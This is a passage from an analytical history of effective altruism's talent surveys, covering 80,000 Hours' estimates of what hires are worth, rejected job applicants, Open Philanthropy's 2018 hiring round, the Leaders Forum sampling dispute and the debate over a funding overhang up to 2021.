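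When leaders gave short periods, small differences in their answers changed the rate a lot. A leader who said one year instead of six months would have a rate of 100% instead of 300%, although few people could defend one answer over the other in the time they had. Some leaders also told 80,000 Hours that they saw little value in the second person because they didn't need two people with the same skills, even though the question allowed that person to work elsewhere. 80,000 Hours listed sensible reasons for a high rate, for instance that a project may collapse without the right recruit, or that today's recruit can manage and attract others next year. But it put little weight on the figures and warned readers not to change career plans because of them.

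At a rate of 41% a year, someone who arrives three years late is worth about 35% as much as someone who arrives now, so the delay loses 65% of the person's value. If the person never arrived, the loss would be only about one and a half times as large. Even if leaders had answered both questions consistently, their values for three years and for a whole career could therefore have differed only modestly.

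The same survey found a much lower discount rate for money. Leaders estimated how large a donation in three years would be worth as much as $100,000 today, and the median answer implied a rate of 16% a year, close to the 14% of 2017. The average nearly doubled, from 15% to 28%, because some organisations gave very high rates. 80,000 Hours suggested that a group close to running out of cash might answer this way.

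### Why the figures do not price the next hire

Critics thought these sums conflicted with the employers' behaviour, because organisations that would supposedly give up $450,000 to keep an assistant were growing slowly and rejecting applicants who looked qualified. On 12 October 2018, three days after announcing the survey, 80,000 Hours replied in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*.

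Its main point was that leaders had valued people they already employed. Those employees had been found, interviewed and trained, and their managers had learned to trust them, whereas a new recruit may turn out badly. All the surveyed groups were fairly small, with under 30 people, and each could absorb only a few newcomers at a time. According to the October post, they had made roughly 30 to 50 hires between them in the previous year. An employer could therefore put a very high value on a recent hire and still turn away good applicants.

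Managers' time can widen the gap between candidates who look similar. *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much*, 80,000 Hours' follow-up of May 2019, gives a hypothetical in which three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and supervising any of them would take management time worth $100,000. After subtracting the value of that time, the first adds $50,000, the second $10,000 and the third nothing. The first candidate adds five times as much as the second while producing only 36% more. In this case, the employer would try hard to keep the first and might not bother to hire the third.

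Leaders may not have counted the other uses of their employees' time or of donors' money. 80,000 Hours admitted that it hadn't prompted them to, which made the figures higher than what a funder should pay. It also thought that leaders would have answered differently about cash in their existing budgets than about extra donations. An organisation that can raise whatever it needs has little use for another million, so its director may ask for several million in compensation for losing an employee without thinking that person especially productive. A director could have imagined passing the spare money to a needier group, but 80,000 Hours doubted that many had.

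Leaders answered quickly, and 80,000 Hours thought that reading the 2017 figures might also have influenced their answers. In defence of the figures, it noted that respondents consistently gave high answers, and that people had widely discussed and largely accepted similar numbers since 2017. But both would also be true if leaders were repeating published numbers, so the agreement between the two surveys is weaker evidence than agreement between two groups who had never seen each other's answers. Other errors could have lowered the figures. 80,000 Hours pointed out that some leaders might feel awkward about naming a large sum, or forget that a junior recruit may later become a manager and make further hiring easier.

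Commenters on the October post debated at length how far to reduce the sums. One, who had recruited for an employer outside the movement, argued that someone holding a job offer should also subtract the cost of training and of building trust, because those costs still lay ahead. Todd replied that leaders had probably already counted ongoing supervision but had left out the hiring process. He guessed that hiring took a month of senior staff time, worth five months of a junior employee's, which would reduce a junior hire's value over 36 months by 5/36, or 14%. The commenter thought evaluation was by far the smaller part of the cost. A 14% deduction would not much change the survey's original message, but the costs of training and a failed appointment could remove most of the value, and there was no survey data to show which estimate was closer.

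The value of a hire also depends on what happens to the runner-up. 80,000 Hours had argued in its operations article that leaders' estimates already allowed for hiring someone else, and might even be too low because the displaced candidate would do good work elsewhere. In the discussion of the survey, the same commenter gave an example in which the best applicant is worth $500,000 a year to an employer and the next best $400,000. The best applicant adds $100,000 by applying if the runner-up finds nothing comparable, but nearly $500,000 if the runner-up finds a post of almost equal value. The commenter had once assumed the runner-up would find such a post, but by October 2018 thought it more likely than not that they would spend a long time unemployed or stay in an ordinary job and donate modestly.

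Wildeford's experience as an employer pointed the same way. He wrote that he had no trouble finding junior staff for Rethink Priorities, its parent organisation Rethink Charity or the separate Charity Science, and was turning away strong applicants. He would not give up hundreds of thousands of dollars for a good hire, and felt more limited by money, management capacity and how fast a team could safely grow. The Life You Can Save, a charity that promotes effective giving, reported much the same. A commenter suggested that Wildeford should be pickier, since candidates differ greatly in their likely impact. He agreed that they differed, but said that many of the people he rejected would still have been worth hiring.

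The 80,000 Hours employee who wrote the trade-off question explained that leaders could judge a current colleague more reliably than they could recall their earlier expectations or predict how a future search would go. But he called the framing "probably a mistake", because readers hadn't understood how far apart the two valuations were. By May 2019, 80,000 Hours thought errors were quite likely inflating the estimates and advised against relying on the exact sums in career decisions. It still took them as evidence that leaders thought recent hires very valuable, plausibly worth more than a six-figure donation every year. It also noted that these organisations opened only about 20 to 40 positions a year.

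80,000 Hours drafted a replacement question for a future survey but had not yet piloted it. In it, leaders who are about to hire imagine a genie offering them either a new applicant or a sum of money to share among any organisations they choose. The applicant would be better than the next-best candidate by as much as their last recruit had seemed to be when hired. This version is about a future hire, compares that hire with the runner-up, and lets the money go where it would do the most good. When Rethink Priorities asked employers in 2024 how much more their first-choice candidate was worth than their second in a typical hiring round, the average answer was $88,737.

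## 2018 to 2020: rejected applicants and the revision of the advice

In June 2018, leaders told 80,000 Hours that they were short of people, and they valued keeping a junior colleague at hundreds of thousands of dollars. At the same time, applicants with excellent records were failing to get jobs at the same organisations. In February 2019, one of these applicants published a full account on the EA Forum.

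### Twenty applications

*After one year of applying for EA jobs* describes 20 applications over 12 months for positions in movement building, grantmaking and work on the long-term future, none of which led to an offer. The applicant, who used a pseudonym so that future employers wouldn't find the post, had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. The post lists the hours spent on each application, which total 298, or between seven and eight weeks of full-time work. The applicant thought that searching for jobs and researching visas would have roughly doubled the total.

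| Outcome | Applications | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected at the last stage, as far as the applicant could tell | 5 | 99 |
| Rejected at an earlier stage | 9 | 123 |
| Refused a grant | 1 | 40 |
| Employer decided to hire nobody | 1 | 10 |
| No reply | 1 | 1 |
| Applicant withdrew | 3 | 25 |

"Twenty applications, no offers" therefore slightly overstates the number of rejections. The five failures at the last stage matter most for the surveys. Employers who gave feedback after a final round usually said that the author would have passed their hiring bar but that somebody else had been better. Employers who are short of suitable people shouldn't often have to reject someone for that reason.

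After reading most of 80,000 Hours' advice, attending several conferences and talking to dozens of people, the author had believed that these organisations were very short of talent and that getting a job would be easy. The author's advisers seem to have believed it too. Six of the ten people the author asked to rank the options put a research analyst job at Open Philanthropy first. More than one person encouraged the author to apply to be Open Philanthropy's chief operating officer, a job that went to the person who had run operations for Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. The author guessed that about half of the employers said the strength of the applicants had surprised them.

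It is hard to say how common such experiences were, because nobody had counted all the applicants. The thread could show that employers turned away strong candidates, but not what share of them. The author knew several people in the top 5% of a demanding course who had applied for at least five of these jobs without success, and one commenter reported more than 20 failed applications in seven months. Another commenter logged at least 101 hours on applications in 2018 and won a place on a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute. A third spent about 70 hours on interviews and tests, and then a week and a half on a paid trial, before the Centre for Effective Altruism made an offer. The author conceded that the person who writes such a post is probably an outlier.

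### Open Philanthropy's round

The funder Open Philanthropy made hiring a major priority for 2018 and thought of new research analysts as a long-term investment, according to its *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*. In February it advertised for "generalists", who would evaluate grants and study which causes deserved money. Muehlhauser (2019), who managed the round, described it in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*. It consisted of a résumé screen, three work tests done at home, an interview and a three-month trial in the office.

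More than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed committed to the mission. Muehlhauser's team selected the 58 who did best on the work tests and invited 17 people to the trial. Twelve took part, starting in September 2018. Open Philanthropy hired four of them, and also hired one applicant without a trial because their tests had been so good.

Muehlhauser concluded that the pool of available people was strong but that Open Philanthropy's "current ability to assess and deploy" them was weak. The team usually didn't have a good idea of who would suit the job until about two months into the trial. Much of the work was new, so there were no finished examples to show the trialists, and he thought producing examples and training materials could take years. One of the three work tests may have favoured people who already knew particular ideas. In the comments on the rejected applicant's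 post, he added that a high score was informative, but that the team often learned nothing from a middling or low one. He suspected that the process turned away many people who would have been good at the job, and said that several of the rejected candidates might excel at Open Philanthropy later.

Assessing people this way was expensive. Open Philanthropy paid the trialists a salary and promised three months of severance pay to anyone it didn't offer a job. Twelve three-month trials come to 36 months of pay. If all eight trialists it didn't hire received severance, the total would be 60 months, or five years' pay to find four analysts. Staff also had to design the work and read it. Muehlhauser doubted that Open Philanthropy would run a trial on that scale again soon, and expected to try out far fewer people each year.

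A large pool of good applicants doesn't necessarily include the best people, however. Muehlhauser judged that 26% of the 58 top scorers, and three of the five people hired, might plausibly not have applied without encouragement from Open Philanthropy. None of the 58 came through cold outreach. An employer with many strong applicants may therefore have good reason to keep saying that it needs researchers. Muehlhauser also worried that some people had begun to avoid applying for fear of wasting employers' time, and told them to apply anyway.

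### The "naive analysis"

In March 2020, *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, by agent18, a reader of 80,000 Hours, compared claims of a talent shortage with organisations' hiring records. It counted an organisation as talent constrained only if it was actively hiring and could not find skilled people. By that standard, it found that Open Philanthropy was not constrained. Nor was the Effective Altruism Foundation, which had received 66 applications in two weeks for two jobs in late 2018, interviewed ten people, given four a trial and hired two. Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to found charities, had gone from 140 applications to about 2,000 in a year, for 15 to 20 places. The analysis also counted Rethink Charity and The Life You Can Save as not constrained, based on Wildeford's remarks about the former and similar remarks from the latter.

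The evidence is limited because agent18 had details of only two hiring rounds, both for generalists or operations staff, and neither at an organisation doing technical AI safety research. The number of applications is also a poor measure of their quality, as Charity Entrepreneurship's 2,000 show. Still, the two rounds make it hard to believe that generalist researchers were scarce in any ordinary sense, although 19 of the leaders surveyed in 2018 had said that their organisations would need more of them.

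agent18 published a reviewer's comments below the essay. The reviewer objected that the essay mixed two claims, one about what leaders say in surveys and one about rejection rates, and treated evidence for either as evidence for both. The reviewer also asked, much as MIRI's recruiter had, whether an organisation that can't afford the salary a researcher would want is short of people or of money. agent18 accepted much of this and added a note at the top saying that the essay had not clearly defined "talent constrained".

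### Why employers can lack people and reject them

80,000 Hours answered that the shortage was of particular skills, not of capable people in general. This is plausible for AI safety. Carrick Flynn of the Future of Humanity Institute had argued in 2017 that AI policy work was held up by a lack of "disentanglement research", which turns vague questions about the long-run effects of AI into definite ones that others can work on. Until that research had advanced, he thought, even extremely talented people would be unable to contribute directly. The field could therefore urgently need a few people who could do this research while having no work for many others. None of the rejected applicant's 20 positions was a technical AI safety research post, so the account is not evidence of whether those posts were hard to fill.

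The same answer works badly for the jobs the applicant did seek. Operations, management and generalist research were the three skills leaders most often said their own organisations would need, and the applicant had applied for posts in operations, project management and research. In these areas, a limit on how many new staff employers could absorb fits the evidence better. One commenter had hired about 20 people elsewhere, usually spending 20 to 40 hours on each post, but spent eight months and hundreds of hours on a first hire for an effective altruist organisation. The role had no equivalent elsewhere, and the commenter feared that dismissing a bad hire would cause trouble in a community where everybody knew everybody.

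80,000 Hours could itself truthfully say that it was short of career coaches while turning most applicants down. When a reader asked why it didn't simply employ more, Howie Lempel, a member of its staff, replied that good coaches needed both a deep understanding of effective altruism and skill in advising, and that most people with both had several other excellent options. Hiring and training also took time from the rest of the team's work. He still endorsed hiring slowly.

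Some employers set very high standards, but that alone seems a weaker explanation. The rejected applicant had repeatedly met the standard and lost to someone else, and Muehlhauser described being unable to tell who would meet it.

Timing may explain part of the conflict. Muehlhauser thought that jobs at the best-known organisations had become much harder to get over the previous couple of years, and that many people, to some extent including himself, had only noticed very recently. Surveys taken in 2017 and reported as stable in 2018 would not have shown this change. Leaders had also answered a question about the next five years, so a director could answer "operations" even if that year's operations post had attracted forty good candidates.

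Readers were misled mainly by how they interpreted the surveys. 80,000 Hours had warned that the positions were not for most people, but other parts of its advice were much more encouraging. agent18 quotes it as telling readers that if they joined the community and proved their competence, "there's a decent chance you'll be able to find a role", whatever their qualifications. No survey had asked a question whose answers could support this claim.

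### Replaceability

An applicant needs to know how much better the organisation would do with them than with the next candidate. Effective altruists call this question replaceability. Suppose an institute has one research post. Its best applicant, Anna, would do work worth $100,000 a year more than her salary, and the runner-up, Ben, would do work worth $90,000 more than his. By taking the job, Anna adds $10,000 a year to what the institute achieves. If she could instead work elsewhere and donate $30,000 a year to the institute, she would help it more by leaving the post to Ben. But if Ben couldn't do the work and the post would otherwise stay empty, Anna would add the full $100,000, so she would help more by taking the job.

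In both cases the institute's director might say, accurately, that Anna's work is worth $100,000. 80,000 Hours told readers of the 2018 results that an employer who could hire someone "only marginally worse" wouldn't pay much extra for their first choice, but the trade-off question did not ask about the runner-up. By agent18's figures, a junior researcher at GiveWell, the charity evaluator, would be responsible for directing about $2.4 million to good charities if no one else could fill the post, but only $244,000 if they were 10% better than the next candidate.

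According to agent18, 80,000 Hours had changed its position. In 2012 it suggested that in a competitive ethical career someone else would simply take your place, in 2014 that this mattered less than people thought, and in 2019 it said that the answer depended on how widely candidates differ. A rough calculation shows why the spread among candidates matters. Among 100 applicants whose ability follows a bell curve, the best will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and the second best about 2.15. If the average applicant would produce 100 units of work, with a standard deviation of 20, the top two would produce about 150 and 143, a gap of 5%. If instead the logarithm of output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that a few people are many times as productive as the rest, the best applicant would typically produce about 43% more than the second.

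Both figures depend on the employer being able to pick out the best applicant. Open Philanthropy often couldn't, even after three work tests. If an employer's tests barely separate the candidates, the person it hires will on average be little better than the one it turns away, even if the candidates differ a lot. The difficulty of assessing people therefore slows hiring and also makes the typical successful applicant easier to replace than the bell curves suggest.

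What happens to Ben also matters. The commenter on the 2018 survey had come to doubt that runners-up find comparable posts. The rejected applicant's year fits that doubt, because the applicant failed in five final rounds and found no similar post.

### "Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'"

80,000 Hours published its clarification, a list of nine misconceptions, in November 2018, three months before the rejected applicant's account. Its main correction is that fields lack specific skills, so the phrase "talent constrained" wrongly suggests that anyone generally talented can contribute. The phrase also wrongly implies that people who can't get a job aren't talented.

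For AI it named four kinds of people:

- machine learning researchers who understand safety, especially those able to do work that defines the field
- operations staff able to run a nonprofit of under 50 people or an academic institute, who also understand the issues around AI
- strategy and policy researchers able to do disentanglement research
- people with the expertise and standing to hold influential government posts, who are dedicated to the problem

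These descriptions are much narrower than anything on the survey forms. The 2018 questionnaire offered "Operations" and "Machine learning / AI technical expertise", and a physics graduate who had organised student conferences could reasonably have thought that "Operations" described her. The survey also asked leaders to rate their shortage of "talent" from 0 to 4, the kind of general statement advised against in the clarification.

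Two other points limit what anyone can infer from a survey. First, skill needs can change quickly. For posts that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier, 80,000 Hours had recently seen employers get so many good applicants that they couldn't choose between the best. It said it had asked about needs over five years partly to deal with this, although the question helps only if directors can foresee those changes. Second, the need for people extends well beyond effective altruist organisations. Government, academia and companies could take far more people.

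The clarification proposed that employers publish their usual ratio of applicants to hires. The rejected applicant wanted this too, and asked employers to say how many people received each "personal" invitation to apply. A friend of the applicant had taken one of these invitations for something close to a job offer. Muehlhauser said his committee was discussing the matter. Annual ratios from each employer would have shown job seekers how many people applied for each hire, which the surveys could not. 80,000 Hours remained unsure whether to encourage more applications or fewer, since it also saw good candidates rule themselves out too early.

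The correction reached readers slowly. 80,000 Hours cross-posted it to the EA Forum and, in April 2019, put a note at the top of the 2018 survey page warning that the page "may be misleading" without it. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research*, a forum post written that month for frustrated job seekers, said that the clarifications had come only after the confusion was widespread and had helped less than 80,000 Hours might have hoped. The rejected applicant was most of the way through a year of applications when the clarification appeared.

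### What the surveys changed in the advice

80,000 Hours said the survey results helped inform its recommendations. It was less specific about which recommendations would have been different without them, and on several points the dates suggest the surveys did not have a large effect.

In 2018 leaders again said that the movement should concentrate on people already involved, and 80,000 Hours wrote that it had reoriented its material that way because it agreed. But it had already reported such a shift alongside the 2017 results, so leaders' answers can at most have reinforced a change under way. 80,000 Hours' *Annual Review* (2019) gives further reasons. The career guide was too basic for the readers 80,000 Hours most wanted, such as computer scientists from leading universities who had read about AI safety, and the organisation was now trying to bring about fewer and larger career changes.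 In 2018 it advised 217 people one-to-one, while 3,800 signed up to the waiting list.

The "priority paths" were a short list of careers that 80,000 Hours considered most valuable, including technical AI safety research, AI policy and operations management. It described the list as its own assessment, backed up by the surveys. The June 2018 questionnaire had asked leaders to put a price on several of these paths, so 80,000 Hours must already have had them in mind. The leaders' agreement is weak support for the list, since many of them had read the same articles and several worked for 80,000 Hours or its main funder.

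The surveys' effect is easiest to trace in operations. The 2017 votes were among the main sources for the March 2018 article promoting operations careers. 80,000 Hours later added a note saying that the article and other efforts had made more people interested in operations work, that several hiring rounds had succeeded, and that the remaining posts had become more competitive.

In the best-documented individual case, Michael Page, a lawyer who was earning to give, told 80,000 Hours that its 2015 article on talent gaps had led him to change course. The article predates all of 80,000 Hours' questionnaires. Page helped to restructure the Centre for Effective Altruism, advised OpenAI on policy, and then joined the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank that works on AI policy. He estimated that he had moved about two years earlier than he otherwise would have.

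Others lost time because they took the message more generally than its writers had intended. agent18 spent a year on a data science course to gain the broadly useful skills that 80,000 Hours had recommended, and was about to study statistics to qualify for generalist research posts before learning how many people were competing for them. According to agent18, 80,000 Hours still said on its main advice page in October 2019 that the biggest need in global priorities research, the study of which problems matter most, was perhaps more researchers, and that there was money to hire them if they "could demonstrate potential in the area".

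## 2019 to 2021: invitation-only forums and the dispute over who was asked

The next Leaders Forum survey went out around 1 July 2019, about three months after 80,000 Hours added its warning to the 2018 results. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and 80,000 Hours wrote the questionnaire together. Of the 56 people who received it, 33 (59%) replied, a lower share than in 2017 or 2018. CEA published the answers that November in *EA Leaders Forum* (Gertler 2019).

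### How CEA drew up the list

CEA began with a list of 58 people. Amy Labenz, who ran the event, collected names and asked outside advisers for more. She, a colleague and CEA's interim director then voted yes, no or maybe on each person, and Labenz made the final decision. The first forum, in 2016, had about 100 invitees. CEA had since narrowed the event to the health and direction of the movement, and it looked for people who helped shape that direction rather than people who mostly did research within one cause. Gertler gave the head of the Against Malaria Foundation as an example of someone outside this group. He thought that person would gain little from most sessions. By the same reasoning, a manager who hired AI safety researchers every month but took no interest in the wider movement probably would not have been invited.

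Six respondents came from Open Philanthropy, four from the Future of Humanity Institute, and three each from 80,000 Hours and CEA. Seven of the 33 worked at named organisations that built AI or studied its risks, compared with eight in each earlier survey. Another three had no employer within the movement and answered as large donors or advisers.

### The skills question in 2019

CEA repeated both skills questions from 2018, one about the leader's own organisation and one about effective altruism as a whole. Rethink Charity, which ran the yearly EA Survey of the movement's members, later published the top answers as percentages of all the options ticked. For the movement, government and policy experts ranked first at 12.9%, followed by management at 12.3%. For leaders' own organisations, generalist researchers ranked first at 9.4%, followed by operations at 8.9% and management at 7.8%. Machine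 learning and AI expertise received about 7% on each question.

These shares look small because they are percentages of boxes ticked rather than of leaders. The 33 leaders ticked 351 boxes across the two questions, and each could tick at most six per question. A share of 12.9% therefore means that between 20 and 25 leaders thought the movement needed more policy experts. As in 2017 and 2018, few of them seem to have wanted one for their own staff.

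To compare the years, Gertler scaled the 2018 figures down because fewer people responded in 2019, and up because each person ticked more boxes. The two corrections almost cancelled out. In the adjusted figures, economists and one-on-one social skills each gained eight ticks, while operations lost 16, falling from about 40 to about 24 and from first place to sixth.

Gertler thought that the movement might have begun to close the operations gap, which fits 80,000 Hours' report of successful hiring rounds. But most of the fall was in the number of leaders who thought the wider movement lacked operations staff, not in the number who wanted them for their own organisation. Rethink Charity's shares imply that 14 to 17 leaders still wanted operations staff for their own organisation, down from 20 in 2018, while fewer than a dozen thought the movement lacked them, down from 21. Gertler suggested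 that leaders might believe other organisations had solved the problem when they had not.

Leaders' ratings of how much a lack of people or money held them back had hardly changed since 2018. Of the 17 comments that Gertler published on other constraints, 11 mention management, mentoring, training or onboarding. One leader wrote that they could have hired more researchers if they had been able to offer better supervision. Another wrote that learning new types of work and training people to do it held the organisation back much more than "the availability of good candidates". Muehlhauser had described the same problem at Open Philanthropy. Six respondents worked there, so several of these comments may come from one employer.

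### Half in London, a third in the Bay Area

Readers of Gertler's post quickly asked who had been left out, and one listed organisations and asked whether each had been invited. A commenter from Rethink Charity replied that neither it nor its projects, including Rethink Priorities, had been invited that year, although they had been in the past. Someone at LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, reported the same.

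Gertler would not go through the rest of the list. He explained that some organisations worked almost entirely with people who might think badly of effective altruism, and did not want to be publicly connected with it. If he answered for some, readers could work out the others. The questioner thought this gave up too much transparency for privacy, doubted that outsiders read the forum, and asked whether it was the real reason. Gertler insisted that it was. He had planned to answer for every organisation until one asked him not to. A MIRI employee defended him, arguing that groups could reasonably want different degrees of association with the movement, and that demanding full disclosure might lead CEA to publish nothing.

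Another commenter looked at the organisations Gertler had named and estimated that about half the respondents were in London and about 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area. The estimates fit the 27 respondents with named employers if "London" includes Oxford and Cambridge. Of the 27, 14 worked at organisations in those three cities, and eight worked at Open Philanthropy, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality in the Bay Area. The commenter also saw a strong tilt toward longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future matters most, and toward AI in particular. Groups concerned with global poverty were "notably missing", the commenter wrote, as were GiveWell's strategy staff, Charity Entrepreneurship, Founders Pledge and others that helped to build the movement.

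The commenter's main worry was that readers might take the respondents to represent the movement's leaders in general and change career because of the results. On average, respondents wanted 54% of the movement's resources to go to the long-term future, 24% to near-term causes such as global health and animal welfare, and 20% to building the movement and comparing causes. The post did warn that it did not represent everyone in effective altruism, "or even every leader of an EA organization", but the commenter thought this still suggested a more or less random selection of leaders.

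Gertler replied that three of the seven organisations the commenter had listed did have invitees, who either didn't attend or didn't fill in the form. CEA's executive director, who had been interim director when the invitations went out, thought the organisers' own networks had probably biased the invitation list, and that readers should regard the attendees as "some people who CEA staff think it would be useful to get together". He thought the name "Leaders Forum" was probably a mistake. He also admitted that CEA had a history of promoting longtermism in "somewhat underhand ways", citing a handbook he had published that over-represented AI safety.

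Privacy explains why CEA withheld names, but not why it gave no breakdown by cause. When a reader asked for one, Gertler replied that many respondents worked on several causes, so any count would be subjective. Yet 80,000 Hours had published such a count for 2018, with ten respondents working on the long-term future, eight on research into priorities, seven on building the movement, four on animals, two on poverty and five on other things. A rough table like that would have given readers most of the information the critics wanted.

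### Why agreement among invitees is weak evidence

The critic who had counted the 2017 respondents by cause had objected on similar grounds in a comment on 80,000 Hours' announcement of that survey. The critic thought that choosing organisations by their founders' commitment to effective altruism favoured work on the far future, a newer field in which more organisations were founded after the movement began. The list also seemed inconsistent to the critic, because it left out the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat and was founded on the movement's principles. 80,000 Hours' research director defended the criterion as a natural grouping, but wanted more answers from charities doing direct work. He added that specialists in one cause had more often declined to compare causes, which could bias the results even if the list was fair.

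This kind of selection can produce a stable majority that doesn't exist in the wider population. Suppose half of a movement's organisations work on long-term risks and half on poverty and animals. If 80% of leaders in the long-term groups and 20% in the others want more policy experts, the true figure is 50%. But if the organisers invite 24 leaders from the long-term groups and six from the rest, 68% of the answers will favour policy experts. Inviting ten times as many people in the same proportions, or asking the same people again a year later, would still give 68%. 80,000 Hours had taken the similarity between the 2017 and 2018 results as a reason for confidence, and many of the 2018 respondents answered again in 2019.

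The answers are also not independent of one another. The 2017 critic imagined two people who favoured the far future entirely because of a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom of how many beings could live in it. A survey would count two votes, although there was only one argument behind them. Statisticians have a formula for the loss: if the errors of n respondents have an average correlation of ρ, their average is about as reliable as that of

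n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent respondents. With 33 leaders and a correlation of 0.1, this is about eight people. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about three. Nobody has measured the correlation among forum attendees, who read the same articles, often shared a funder and had just been invited to discuss strategy together, but it is unlikely to be zero. The critic proposed asking leaders to weigh each argument separately, or at least to say how far they were relying on their peers.

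This affects leaders' answers about their own organisations less, because a director's knowledge of which posts are hard to fill doesn't depend on their worldview. The sample still determines whose posts are counted. For AI safety, a longtermist sample has the advantage that its members had thought about the subject.

In 2018, 80,000 Hours had tried to test how much the choice of respondents mattered. It wrote to 20 people at GiveWell or at charities that GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators had recommended, all of whom had identified as effective altruists before taking their jobs. Thirteen replied and, like the leaders, estimated how much good a donation to each of four funds would do. The table shows the median answers, with the fund for building the movement set at 100.

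| Fund | Leaders | Staff of poverty and animal charities |
|---|---|---|
| EA Community | 100 | 100 |
| Long-Term Future | 167 | 100 |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | 133 |
| Global Health and Development | 5 | 33 |

The leaders thought a dollar for the long-term future did about 17 times as much good as a dollar for animals, while the charity staff thought it did three-quarters as much. 80,000 Hours pointed out that the staff were not simply loyal to their own causes, since nearly half of their votes for the best fund went to the long-term or community funds, while no leader working in those two areas rated poverty or animals as highly as their own. It also merged the two groups and found that the long-term and community funds still came out ahead. But the merged group had 27 leaders and only 13 charity staff, and the staff had probably met many of the same arguments as the leaders before they chose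 their jobs. Thirteen people are too few to establish what charity staff in general believed, but their answers show that the ranking depended heavily on who was invited.

80,000 Hours considered other explanations for why leaders differed from ordinary members, 41% of whom had named poverty as their top priority in a 2017 survey. Leaders might have studied the arguments for longer, followed intellectual fashion, or hired people who agreed with them. The survey could not distinguish between these explanations.

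Gertler had referred readers who wanted a more representative picture to the EA Survey, which collects answers from thousands of members. It covers job seekers rather than employers, but it helps to show what the leaders' list meant for people looking for work. Rethink Charity found that 1,206 members in 2019 had at least three years of work experience or graduate study in some skill. Software engineering was the most common, at 27%. Management had 214 people with that much experience, government and policy 118, and machine learning 103, but technical AI safety had only 13. Meanwhile, 607 members had never worked at an effective altruist organisation but had applied to one or planned to work at one, nearly three times the 207 who worked at one at the time. These numbers are consistent with both a real shortage of AI safety researchers and many disappointed applicants.

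### Todd's stages

On 80,000 Hours' podcast in November 2020, Benjamin Todd offered a way to reconcile the surveys with the applicants' experience. He thought the movement had passed through stages, each with its own bottleneck. At first it lacked money to pay staff and run events, and then it lacked talented people willing to work on whatever seemed most pressing. By 2020, in his view, it lacked specialists who could contribute immediately, and the managers and organisational capacity to train everyone else. He thought coordination might be the next bottleneck, and that other social movements might go through the same stages.

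The third stage matches the comments from 2019 well. The dates are harder to check, because leaders' ratings of talent and funding constraints barely changed between 2018 and 2019, and no survey had measured management capacity itself. Employers may have been short of managers all along and only noticed once good applicants began to arrive in large numbers.

### Money against people, July 2021

In *Is effective altruism growing?*, Todd returned to the balance between money and people. He estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruist causes, up from about $10 billion in 2015. Nearly half, $22.5 billion, was the fortune behind Good Ventures, the foundation whose grants Open Philanthropy recommended. A further $16.5 billion belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. He compared this funding with about 7,400 active members, a number that had grown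 by perhaps 14% in the previous year. He described the post as closer to "notes from a podcast" than careful research, and thought the funding total could easily be wrong by $10 billion.

Todd illustrated a "funding overhang" with round numbers. He supposed that donors employ 30% of members at $100,000 each and can spend 2% of their capital every year without running it down.

| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
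| Committed money | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Members | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Yearly cost of employing 30% of them | $75 million | $225 million |
| Yearly income at 2% | $200 million | $1,000 million |
| Overhang | $125 million | $775 million |

The number of members had tripled while money had grown fivefold, so the surplus was about six times as large. Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a crash, and it went bankrupt in November 2022. Removing the FTX founders' $16.5 billion from the 2021 column reduces the income to $670 million and the surplus to $445 million, still more than three times the 2015 figure. On Todd's assumptions, there would have been a surplus without FTX, but it depended on the price of Facebook shares, the main source of the Good Ventures money.

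Such an overhang doesn't mean that money is easy to get. Todd estimated that donors were giving away about $420 million a year, roughly 1% of what they had committed. Donors need people to think of projects, run them and decide which to fund, and he named researchers with ideas for large projects, founders and managers, and grantmakers as the scarcest. He would typically have preferred one more good person in such a role to a new donor giving $3 million a year, and often to one giving $10 million. AI safety was a hard case because there had been no existing field to fund, unlike in biosecurity, where donors could spend money without first finding members of the movement to do the work.

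Todd's equivalent figure for supporting roles, such as research assistants, operations specialists and machine learning engineers, was $400,000 to $4 million a year. Even the bottom of that range is more than twice the $150,000 a year implied by the 2018 survey's median for a junior hire. These were one person's impressions, and he was valuing a person added to the whole movement. He also said there were few such jobs. He had counted about 40 on 80,000 Hours' job board in two months, or 240 a year, and guessed that about 1,000 early-career members were looking for them. He thought the number was low because a leader has to create each post and supervise whoever fills it.

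### One employer asks for engineers

By then AI companies were hiring for safety work on a scale that forum surveys had not captured. On 23 November 2021 Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, published *AI safety needs great engineers* on LessWrong. He wrote that Anthropic was "bottlenecked on aligned engineering talent", meaning great software engineers who also cared about the risks of AI. He said the company would always like more researchers and operations staff, but a shortage of engineers was limiting its safety work. Several other safety organisations had told him the same.

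Jones traced the need to a change in safety research. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could do a surprisingly wide range of tasks. Before then, safety researchers had to predict what might go wrong with advanced systems. Now they could look for early versions of those problems in a working model. This required custom software that ran to hundreds of thousands or millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had learned to handle projects of that size.

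He proposed a test readers could use on themselves. Someone able to write a substantial pull request (a proposed change to shared code) for a major machine learning library such as PyTorch should apply at once, and someone who could get there with a month or two of effort was close. This was much more useful to a job seeker than "Machine learning / AI technical expertise" on a survey form, because a programmer could try it in a weekend.

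Six days later, Jones sent the post to a mailing list for women in machine learning. In that message, *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic* (2021), he called the post "a long-form pitch for the role" and linked to the vacancy. His interest in attracting applicants is a reason to discount his general claim about AI safety, for which he gave no figures. His claim about Anthropic is stronger evidence than most survey answers because the company was advertising the jobs he described.

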